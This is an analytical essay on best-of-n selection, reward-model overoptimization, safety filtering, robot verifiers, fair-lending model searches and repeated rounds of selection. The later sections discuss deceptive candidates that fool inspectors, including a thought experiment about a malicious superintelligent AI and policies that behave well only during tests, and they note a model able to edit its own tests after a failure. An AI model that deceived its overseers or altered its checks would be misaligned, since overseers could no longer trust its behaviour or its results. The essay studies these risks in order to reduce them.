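Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring success with the win rate instead. The win rate is the probability that the chosen response is truly better than a fresh response from the same source, with ties counting as half a win.

They also measure the selector's error differently. Multiplying every score by ten changes the mean squared error but not which candidate has the highest score, so they count how often the selector puts two responses in the wrong order. If δ is the share of pairs in the wrong order, the loss in win rate is at most, leaving out constants:

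N · δ · ln(1/δ) + E

E is the share of the ideal policy's output that selection could not reproduce if it could make each response at most N/ln(1/δ) times as common. E falls as the pool grows, and in the 10% example it is zero once N/ln(1/δ) reaches 10.

Sriraman and Block prove that no selection rule can do better than this in general, apart from the logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is therefore statistically optimal for win rate when N is well chosen. It is still vulnerable to reward hacking because the first part grows with N, so a developer who chooses too large a pool can lose the benefit.

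This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a response can lose a lot of value without losing many comparisons. In the trap example with 1,000 candidates, the trap is worth 0.32 less than the good response, but it still beats the worthless response, which makes up almost 90% of the source's output. Its win rate is about 90%, compared with 95% for the good response. Sriraman and Block explain the difference between the two theories in the same way. The earlier proofs use rare responses whose values differ greatly, and such responses barely affect the win rate. If every response is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen pool size.

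Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural measure for chatbots. Developers usually learn about quality by asking people which of two responses is better, and such comparisons may not define a true numerical value. This argument is reasonable for helpfulness or writing style but much weaker for safety, because a slightly clumsy response and a catastrophic one each count as one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block also prove that a low rate of ordering mistakes can't guarantee a small loss in average value.

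Win rate also has little room to improve in large pools. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, it can't exceed n/(n + 1) with n candidates, which is 91% for 10 candidates and 99% for 100. Beyond 100 candidates, even a perfect selector could gain at most one percentage point.

The win-rate formula is far too cautious for choosing N. A selector that orders 83% of pairs correctly has a δ of 0.17, so N · δ exceeds 1 at six candidates and the formula no longer guarantees anything. Yet in the simulation by Gui and colleagues, a selector with that accuracy kept making better choices as the number of candidates grew to 32.

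### Measuring the peak

These theories bound how bad selection can get, but a developer also needs to know what typically happens. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, reported that accuracy peaked at about 400 candidates when a learned verifier chose among solutions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then measured this kind of rise and fall systematically.

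Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have been very expensive. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true value of each response. They used 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of language model responses to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then picked the response with the highest proxy score from pools of up to 60,000 and checked its gold score.

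The average gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues calculated from the pool size with the formula given earlier. α describes how quickly the gain rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. The gain peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

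Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000. That makes it better evidence than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the curve peaks at d = 2, or about 148 candidates.

| Pool size | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

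Going somewhat past the peak reduces the gain only slightly, and 1,000 candidates still give 95% of the maximum. But the pool size at the peak depends heavily on β. Halving β doubles the maximum gain and moves the peak to d = 4, which corresponds to about 24 million candidates. A developer with only a rough estimate of β can't calculate the best pool size precisely and has to find it by measurement.

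In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy model grew, so larger proxies supported larger pools. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the model generating the responses, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the best pool size depended mainly on the selector, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

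Independent Gaussian errors could not have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra length stopped helping.

The curve is an average over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave very differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the selected answer's proxy score never fell as the number of candidates grew, but its gold score fell and then rose. With ten candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates it was an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 it was an answer about a pothole (0.55).

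The gold model also rated the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so its scores were not ground truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

### How training data changes the limit

A reward model usually becomes more accurate with more training data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved them, but α and β didn't vary with the amount of data in a simple way.

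Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide a formula for the effect of data. If M is the number of comparisons used for training and K is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain, so adding data or selecting harder helps only if it raises the smaller one.

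The formula comes from a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent Gaussian true value with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The proof gives two separate limits.

The first comes from the KL divergence. A policy close to the source can't give only the very best responses, because the source rarely gives them. Aouad and colleagues show that for any positive number t, the gain is at most:

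K/t + tσ²/2

This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The selector has no information about the others, so choosing among them gives only average value. At best, it picks the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, and that maximum is on average at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

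To show that a selector can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses. This takes about M comparisons and gives the complete ranking, so the selector can pick the best relevant response in the group. The group size grows only as the square root of M, but taking a square root halves a logarithm, so for large M and K the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Random mistakes in the comparisons change the constants but not the form of the result.

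Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. For each proxy, they measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates.

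R² measures how well each curve fits, as the share of the variation in the results that the curve accounts for. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, R² was 0.992 for √(ln M), 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The results were similar with a method that gives higher-scoring responses more weight instead of always taking the top one, as best-of-n does.

This is strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but only modest evidence that it grows as √(ln M) rather than ln M. Statistical tests favored √(ln M) for the two larger proxies when the labels had no errors. With noisy labels, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

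The explanation is also less certain than the curve. The simplified model assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other, but a trained reward model generalizes. The proxies' success depended on generalization because all 128 test prompts were new. The simplified model also assumes that gold scores are Gaussian, and the real scores weren't exactly Gaussian.

### From training data to pool size

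The theory also implies how the largest useful pool grows with the selector's training data. According to the upper limit, stronger selection stops helping when K reaches about ln(pM). For a large pool, best-of-n has a KL divergence of about ln N − 1. Setting the two equal gives:

N ≈ e · p · M

In this case the useful pool size grows in proportion to the training data. The method of comparing every pair in a group gives a lower figure, because K then has to match ln(p√(2M)):

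N ≈ e · p · √(2M)

The formula from Huang and colleagues gives a third estimate. If the selector's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does in many simple statistical models, then ε falls as 1/√M and the best N grows as the cube root of M.

| Basis of the estimate | Useful pool size grows as | Increase from 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case formula of Huang and colleagues | M^(1/3) | 4.6 times |
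| Pairwise ranking by Aouad and colleagues | M^(1/2) | 10 times |
| Upper limit of Aouad and colleagues | M | 100 times |

In all three estimates, a selector with more training data can support more candidates, but the number varies widely between them. They also don't give a value for N, since a developer would not normally know p or C.

The chosen response improves much less than the pool grows. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 26%. Improving the source of candidates may therefore help more than collecting many more comparisons.

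Exceeding the limit of Aouad and colleagues isn't necessarily harmful. Their theory assumes a selector that makes the best possible use of its data, so the scores of the candidates it picks are accurate on average. Past the limit, adding candidates would stop improving this selector's choices but would not make them worse. With real reward models, extra candidates can make the choices worse, as the OASST results show, and the limit doesn't predict where that begins.

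### Averages and rare, severe failures

The pool size with the best average value could still make catastrophes far more common. Suppose a catastrophic response appears once in a million draws and the selector gives it the highest score. With a pool of 1,000, best-of-n returns it about once in every 1,000 selections. If selection raises the average value of the other selected responses by 0.4 and each catastrophe lowers the value by 100, the overall average still rises by about 0.3.

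Small tests would usually miss such a failure. If a selector fails badly on one prompt in 1,000, a set of 128 prompts has an 88% chance of containing no example. Even if the failure appears, an experiment with a gold model records it only if the gold model detects the harm.

In principle, the formula from Huang and colleagues accounts for severity, because squaring gives large errors more weight. If the selector overrates the one-in-a-million response by 100, that response alone adds 0.01 to the mean squared error, a hundred times the total in the numerical example. But a developer has to estimate the error from a sample, and 10,000 labeled responses would have only a 1% chance of including the catastrophic one. Without it, the selector would look accurate enough to support a large pool.

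## Filtering for safety and then maximizing reward

A safety filter often passes several candidates. Choosing the one with the highest reward, the obvious way to decide among them, can remove most of the safety benefit of filtering.

In the running example, a pool of 100 candidates contains 10 safe and 90 unsafe ones, and 9 of each pass the safety test. A random choice among those 18 is safe half the time, as with a single filter. Suppose that unsafe policies tend to earn more reward, as when the delivery robot saves time by passing close to people. If rewards in each group are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the unsafe group's average is higher by 1, the highest-reward candidate among the 18 is safe only 12% of the time, slightly more often than the 10% for a random choice from the untested pool.

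Larger pools make the result worse:

| Pool size | Candidates of each kind that pass | Chance that the highest-reward candidate is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 900 | 2.5% |

The filter still helps a developer who is going to maximize reward anyway. Without it, the highest-reward candidate in a pool of 100 would be safe only 0.6% of the time.

This failure doesn't require any error in the reward, because the unsafe candidates ranked highest do earn more. If unsafe candidates had an advantage of half a standard deviation, the highest-reward candidate would be safe 27% of the time. If safe candidates instead had an advantage of one standard deviation, it would be safe 88% of the time. A developer can't easily find out which case applies, because the unsafe candidates that pass are the ones the test can't distinguish from safe ones.

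A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave about eight safe candidates and one unsafe candidate. The highest-reward candidate would then be safe 64% of the time, compared with 89% for a random choice among those left.

### Reversing the order or adding the scores

If the developer sets a fixed threshold for reward and another for safety, the order of the two filters doesn't matter, because the same candidates pass both. The order matters when the last step takes a maximum. A developer can filter for safety and then choose the candidate with the highest reward, or require a minimum reward and then choose the candidate with the highest safety score. A third option is to choose the candidate with the highest weighted sum of the two scores.

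To compare these rules, we need a test that gives a number instead of a pass or fail. Suppose its scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2.56 for safe candidates and 0 for unsafe ones. A pass mark of 1.28 then gives the same error rates as the running example. Rewards are the same as before, and all 100 candidates have high enough rewards to be useful.

| Selection rule | Chance that the chosen candidate is safe |
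|---|---|
| Pass the safety test, then highest reward | 12% |
| Pass the safety test, then random choice | 50% |
| Highest sum, equal weights | 59% |
| Highest sum, safety counted twice | 90% |
| Enough reward, then highest safety score | 99% |

The last three rules do better partly because they use the size of the safety score, which a pass/fail test discards. Their performance also depends on how the test's errors are distributed at very high scores. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution with the same 90% and 10% pass rates, picking the candidate with the highest safety score would yield a safe one 74% of the time instead of 99%.

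The reverse order can fail because its reward requirement may exclude every safe candidate. If only the top fifth of candidates meet the requirement, there is a 32% chance that at least one safe candidate remains, because safe candidates earn less reward. A weighted sum of reward and safety has no strict cutoff for either, so a candidate that clearly fails the safety test can still be chosen if its reward is high enough.

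### An experiment with robot policies

Khattar and colleagues tested a weighted sum of safety and task progress on a simulated robot arm, using the cycle of sampling, scoring and acting described earlier. They also examined what filtering for safety and then maximizing reward would have chosen.

Their policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tasks came from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which the robot must handle objects while obeying rules about how to grip them and about avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. The 60 cases consisted of four groups of five tasks at three levels of difficulty. The robot attempted each case ten times in every setting, for up to 200 control steps. At each decision, the policy proposed 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 plans, and the robot followed the chosen one for five steps before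 choosing again.

The perfect verifier predicted each plan's results with the same simulator that later ran the plan. One faulty verifier had the ten-centimeter position errors mentioned earlier. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. Safety and task progress had equal weight in every total score.

The table shows the results for all 60 cases. Safe completion means that the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

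| Verifier | Plans per decision | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| The three faulty verifiers together | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

With a perfect verifier, violations fell by more than half, far more than chance would explain in 600 attempts. With the faulty verifiers, they fell by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. On average, choosing among 75 plans with a faulty verifier did not make the robot less safe, but it lost most of the safety benefit of a perfect verifier.

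The perfect verifier did not eliminate violations either. It checked only five steps ahead, and the weighted sum could still select a plan that the verifier had flagged as breaking a rule.

### Selected cases that got worse

Results on some tasks got worse as the number of plans grew. Khattar and colleagues chose the following examples after seeing the results, so they show what can happen, not how often.

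| Selected case | Verifier error | Plans per decision | Safe completion | Violations | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-robot tasks, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Obstacle tasks, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
| Handing over a soda can | Position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
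| Placing a frying pan | Position errors | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10 |

The samples are small. In the banana task, violations rose from four in ten attempts to eight in ten, a difference that could be due to chance, especially in a case picked from many. When Khattar and colleagues looked at 18 attempts per case instead of ten, safe completion in the human-robot tasks still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the decline in the obstacle tasks weakened.

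The frying pan is the clearest example of how selection can favor the verifier's errors. As the number of plans increased from 5 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen plans rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it succeeded every time with a perfect verifier. In the first two rows of the table, the predicted scores also fell when the number of plans increased from 30 to 75, so the declines there are weaker evidence that selection favored the verifier's errors.

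### Accepted and missed unsafe choices

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose an unsafe plan. In an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the plan's progress score outweighs the penalty. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation.

A developer can prevent the choice of plans with predicted safety violations by giving safety more weight or by rejecting all such plans. Khattar and colleagues call the second, stricter rule safety-first selection. It keeps only the plans that look safe, then picks the one with the most task progress.

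Safety-first selection can't prevent the choice of an unsafe plan that looks safe. If such a plan wins under the weighted sum, it has the highest progress score of all the plans that look safe, so safety-first selection picks it too.

To count these misses, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from the 40 cases at the two easier levels, where the verifier had position errors and the policy had proposed 75 plans. They applied safety-first selection to the first 5 plans at each decision, then to the first 10, and so on. The rule chose an unsafe plan at 95 decisions with 5 plans and at 161 with all 75. An attempt included at most 40 decisions, so 161 is at least 1% of the total.

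If unsafe plans that pass the filter tend to make faster progress than safe ones, the plan with the fastest progress is more likely to be unsafe as the pool grows, as in the running example.

Part of the increase may instead come from choosing a plan in situations where a robot with fewer plans would have stopped. With 5 plans, every plan looked unsafe at 268 decisions, so the rule chose nothing and the count excluded those decisions. With 75 plans, at least one plan always looked safe. If a quarter of those 268 decisions ended in a missed unsafe choice, they would account for the whole increase from 95 to 161. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping would have been safe.

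Missed unsafe choices also increased with the other two faulty verifiers, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. Those counts come from separate runs that used the weighted sum.

### Softmax selection and recalibrated weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 plans. The first was softmax selection, which samples a plan instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Each plan's probability is proportional to exp(β × score / σ), where σ is the typical spread of scores at one decision. A larger β favors the highest-scoring plans more strongly.

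| Verifier error | Safe completion, top score → softmax | Violations, top score → softmax | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position errors | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% | 8 |

These gains are encouraging but uncertain. They are the better results from four values of β, and with 600 attempts per setting, a gain of four points in safe completion is only about one and a half standard errors. With the weak-arm error, softmax selection achieved more safe completions than taking the top score from the perfect verifier. That could be luck, or it could mean that a score covering five steps is a poor guide to a whole task. No single β was best for every error, so a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the verifier wouldn't know which to use.

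The second remedy was to recalculate the weights on safety and progress. For each faulty verifier, Khattar and colleagues looked for the pair of weights that gave the chosen plans the best score in the accurate simulator. In the human-robot tasks at the hardest level, where the simulated arm was too strong, softmax selection gave 43 safe completions in 50 attempts with the new weights, compared with 34 with the original weights.

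Across all the cases, the new weights slightly reduced violations with the strong-arm error, from 5.4% to 4.4%. With the weak-arm error, violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%, and safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. The weights for these two errors came from only 90 decisions in three cases.

With position errors, the weight on safety that maximized the combined score was zero, evidently because the noisy safety predictions added too little to be worth using. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. A developer who adjusts weights to maximize a combined score can therefore end up with a selector that ignores its safety test.

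All these results come from one policy in a simulator, with errors that the researchers added. A learned verifier on a real robot would make other kinds of mistakes, which might be more or less closely tied to task progress.

### Lenders that search for a fairer model

Credit scoring is an example of the reverse order. A lender wants a model that accurately predicts who will repay. US law has also treated some lending policies as discriminatory when they disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally, if another policy would meet the lender's needs about as well with a smaller disparity. So a lender can train many models, keep those that are accurate enough, and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups.

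Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that, because of underspecification, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found some support for this when its examiners used automated tools to look for alternatives to credit card lenders' scoring models. According to its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), for most of the models, examiners found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy. They told the lenders to search for such models themselves.

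Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much such models vary. They trained about four million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. They measured both on the full datasets, so the differences were not just due to chance in a small test set. However, the ranges combine models from 45 samples of data, so a lender with a single dataset might see less variety.

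A short search captured most of the benefit. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Hays and colleagues also give a formula that tells a lender when to stop. With 95% confidence throughout the search, the chance that the next model will beat the best of the first t is at most:

1 − (20(t − 1) + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This chance is 11% after 61 models and 1% after 1,001. Since a disparity can't fall below zero, multiplying the chance by the best disparity so far gives an upper limit on the expected improvement. If the best model has a disparity of 5 points, one more model would reduce it on average by at most 0.56 points after 61 models and 0.05 points after 1,001. The formula limits how much a longer search could add, but it doesn't show that the improvement already found is real.

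### How much accuracy is enough?

The accuracy requirement caused a dispute at Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart and two advocacy groups had agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test Upstart's model. According to the firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax found a promising alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but the parties never agreed on whether such a model would be accurate enough.

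Relman Colfax proposed accepting any model whose average error fell within the normal range of uncertainty for the existing model. Upstart compared the two models directly on the same data and rejected any measurable loss of accuracy. Relman Colfax warned that lenders might rarely or never adopt an alternative if it had to match the existing model's accuracy exactly. The existing model has an advantage in this comparison because its developers optimized it for accuracy.

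In one experiment, Relman Colfax trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on Upstart's scale when tested on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. A strict accuracy requirement could therefore have excluded a model that would have done almost as well as the baseline in use. The evidence is limited because the firm had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to decide which variables to remove from the alternative. The experiment also tested only whether the loss of accuracy persisted, not whether the reduction in disparity did.

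Federal pressure on lenders to run these searches has since weakened. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission joined other agencies in no longer enforcing claims based on unintended disparities, as Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). In October two organizations sued the CFPB for removing or narrowing three fair-lending protections, according to a press release from a group that represents them, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

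### Do the improvements persist on new data?

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) trained 10,000 models in each setting, drew up to 100 at random, and chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of data. They then evaluated it on a separate test set and compared it with the average of the models drawn.

On Adult, a large public income dataset, the improvement persisted for every type of model. The gap in selection rates was 4.5 percentage points smaller for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and between 0.6 and 1.0 for random forests. The random forests also became slightly better at prediction, while logistic regression became worse. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset where the models had little disparity to begin with, none of the improvements was statistically significant.

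Even when the search helped, it did not reliably find the best model. With 100 models to choose from, the chosen model also had the smallest disparity on the test set 30% to 73% of the time on Adult. On German Credit, it did so only 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, close to the 1% expected from a random pick, because the selection data contained almost no information about which model was best.

A single test can make the most discriminatory type of model look like the least discriminatory. In *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024), researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using ten random divisions into training and test data. Logistic regression had an average disparity of 20.1%, about twice that of the other three. But on one division its disparity was only 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A lender who tested only on that division would have chosen logistic regression,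 and a dishonest lender could have picked that division on purpose.

Testing on several random divisions of the data would expose this mistake, but it can't show what happens when the applicants change. The same researchers trained models on mortgages from one part of Boston and tested them on another part, then did a similar experiment with income data. The disparity grew in all eight comparisons, and for logistic regression on the mortgage data it rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. On both datasets, the model with the smallest disparity in the original population did not have the smallest in the new one.

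## When selection turns into an optimization target

The calculations so far assume that the source of the candidates stays the same while the selector works. In practice, the outcome of one selection often influences which candidates come next. There are four cases:

1. The developer produces a pool without any knowledge of the selector and chooses from it once, as in MacDermott's test of passers-by.
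2. The developer trains the generator (whatever produces the candidates) on the winners and draws the next pool from it.
3. The developer looks at the test results and revises the training method before trying again.
4. The candidates themselves anticipate the test, and a candidate that can do this may behave well only during the test, however small the pool.

When a developer selects only once, the size of the pool limits how much the selector's mistakes can affect the result. That effect builds up over rounds if winners or test results are used to produce the next pool.

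### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Even a single selection can find a candidate that looks as if someone designed it to fool the selector. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2014 with a thought experiment about choosing among possible futures.

Suppose people confine a malicious superintelligent AI to designing future worlds, and they inspect each design and approve or reject it. The AI would offer what Armstrong calls a siren world, which inspectors find irresistible but which hides terrible suffering. The suffering would be easy to hide because a whole world is far more complicated than any inspection of it.

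Armstrong then removes the AI from the argument. The siren world is possible whether or not anybody designs it, so a search through all possible worlds would find it, and a search that ranks worlds by how well they pass inspection would put it near the top. The same reasoning applies to policies. Some settings of a neural network's parameters produce perfect behavior on a given set of tests and terrible behavior elsewhere, although nobody designed them to do so.

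One reply is that good worlds should outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs both the suffering and some means of hiding it. Armstrong answers that a search can also go wrong by selecting a marketing world, where everything serves to impress the inspector but nothing evil is hidden. People in a truly happy world would not spend their days announcing their happiness to a hypothetical observer, so a world that forced them to do so could score higher.

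Adding more stages of inspection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the inspectors read a short summary of each world, then run automated checks, then have a person look at whatever is left. Armstrong points out that the three stages together are one longer inspection, and the search will find the worlds that do best on all of it. Extra stages still help when the pool is small, as the running example showed. But if a new stage catches 90% of the deceptive candidates that passed the earlier ones, a search ten times as wide will find as many that pass every stage as before.

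### How wide is too wide?

In the discussion of his post, Armstrong supposed, for illustration, that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. If the search includes one of these deceptive worlds, that world gets the top score. The chance that a random search of M worlds includes at least one world of a type with frequency q is about 1 − e^(−Mq).

| Worlds searched | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance of finding a deceptive world, which then wins |
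|---|---|---|
| 10^99 | 9.5% | 1 in 10^21 |
| 10^101 | 99.995% | 1 in 10^19 |
| 10^102 | almost 100% | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^119 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 10^120 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10^121 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

Armstrong suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 worlds, which is enough to find an acceptable world but far too few to find a deceptive one. For a more realistic case, suppose one policy in ten is safe and one in 10,000 is deceptive. A pool of 29 policies has a 95% chance of containing a safe policy and a 0.3% chance of containing a deceptive one. A pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing a deceptive one. The developer would have to know both frequencies to choose the right pool size, and the frequency of deceptive policies is especially hard to measure because they pass the tests.

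Commenters objected that a narrower search leaves the proportions unchanged, with 10^20 acceptable worlds for every deceptive one whether the search covers 10^101 worlds or 10^121. Someone who takes the first world that passes inspection therefore has the same tiny chance of getting a deceptive one. Armstrong accepted that taking the first acceptable world was better than his own proposal. Search size matters only to someone who takes the top-scoring world, because a single deceptive world outscores any number of acceptable ones.

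The same objection applies to raising the pass mark. The highest-scoring world is probably not the best one, but it isn't necessarily bad. If score and true value were unrelated among the worlds that pass, the top scorer would be as good on average as a random choice from them. For it to be worse, a higher score must at some point mean lower true value. Armstrong thinks it usually would, because effort put into one goal can't go to others, so a world with as many bananas as possible would probably have no apples. A commenter replied that some goals improve together, even if nobody asks for both.

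For real selectors, this is an empirical question, and the answer varies. In the public data that Gui and colleagues examined, the highest-scoring responses were rarely worse than average. But those pools were small, and Armstrong's argument is about very wide searches.

Nobody can inspect 10^101 candidates one at a time, but a developer who trains on winners can get the equivalent of selecting from an enormous pool while comparing only a few candidates at once.

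### How rounds of selection multiply

Suppose a developer draws n candidates, keeps the top scorer, and does this many times to collect a large set of winners. The developer then trains a new generator that learns the distribution of those winners perfectly, and repeats the process with it.

As before, let u be a score quantile in the original source, so that a winner falls below u with probability uⁿ. The new generator produces winners directly, so the same is true of each of its draws. The best of n such draws falls below u with probability:

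(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²)

This is the distribution of the best of n² draws from the original source. Each further round raises the expression to the power n, so k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k.

The next table uses n = 16. The last column applies the result to the earlier example of a pool that is 95% safe, where the unsafe candidates' scores have a lower average but a wider spread.

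| Rounds | Equivalent pool | KL divergence from the original source (nats) | Chance that the winner is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 2 | 256 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.3 | 86% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 10.1 | over 99% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 12.9 | over 99% |

Each selection in this process compares at most 16 candidates. A developer who tested the selector on pools of 16 would find that it picks an unsafe candidate 7% of the time, and might conclude that it was safe to use in every round. Adding up the divergence from each round is also misleading, because five rounds at about 1.8 nats each total only 9.2 nats.

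With perfect learning, 84 rounds would match Armstrong's search of 10^101 worlds, and 100 rounds would match a search of 10^120 worlds, which a deceptive world would probably win.

Perfect learning is a strong assumption. After one round, the generator has been trained only on the winners of small pools. To match the best of a million, it must produce candidates rarer than most of those it learned from. A real generator may fail to do this, in which case the rounds add less than the formula predicts. It may also exaggerate whatever the winners have in common, such as length, and produce candidates the original source would almost never produce.

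Repeating the selection also has different effects with rankings and filters. If a pass/fail test always gives the same verdict on the same candidate, a generator that perfectly learns the distribution of accepted candidates will produce only candidates that pass, so a second round with the same test changes nothing. In the running example, the safe share would rise from 10% to 50% and stay there. Selecting by rank keeps favoring higher scores in every round, as long as the candidates' scores differ.

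### Training language models on their own best answers

The simplest real version of this loop is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) describes generating several responses to each prompt, ranking them with a reward model, and fine-tuning the starting model on the top ones. He adds that researchers have published little about details such as which prompts to use or how to choose the reward model.

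Meta used this method for *Llama 2* (2023), sampling responses only from its largest chat model and then training the smaller models on the highest-scoring ones. The smaller models could therefore pick up any fault that the reward model scored highly, even though they hadn't generated the responses.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. For each prompt, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 responses from the latest model and used a reward model to choose the best. If each new model learned to reproduce the chosen responses perfectly and the reward model stayed fixed, six rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of between one million and 729 million responses. The actual selection pressure was surely much lower, because Meta mixed the chosen responses with other data and collected new human judgments in every round.

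In the early rounds, the training data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so Meta added rules to remove or rebalance them. That fits the idea that selection amplifies a reward model's biases, though Meta did not trace the cause. A strict quality filter for code lowered benchmark performance at first, mostly because it rejected too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta also found that training its largest model on data the model had generated itself did not help, and could make it worse, until Meta began running the generated programs to check them. This check had a loophole, because the model also wrote the tests, and after a failure it could change either the program or the test.

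A more recent example is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to turn a description of a program into conditions that a computer can check. Over three rounds, the system made 12,225 attempts and accepted 4,960. When an AI judge rejected an attempt, the generator was given the judge's reasons for its next try at repairing it, with up to 8 tries in the first two rounds and 16 in the last. This feedback, together with learning from the accepted attempts, makes it easier for the generator to fix real faults but also to find out what satisfies the judge.

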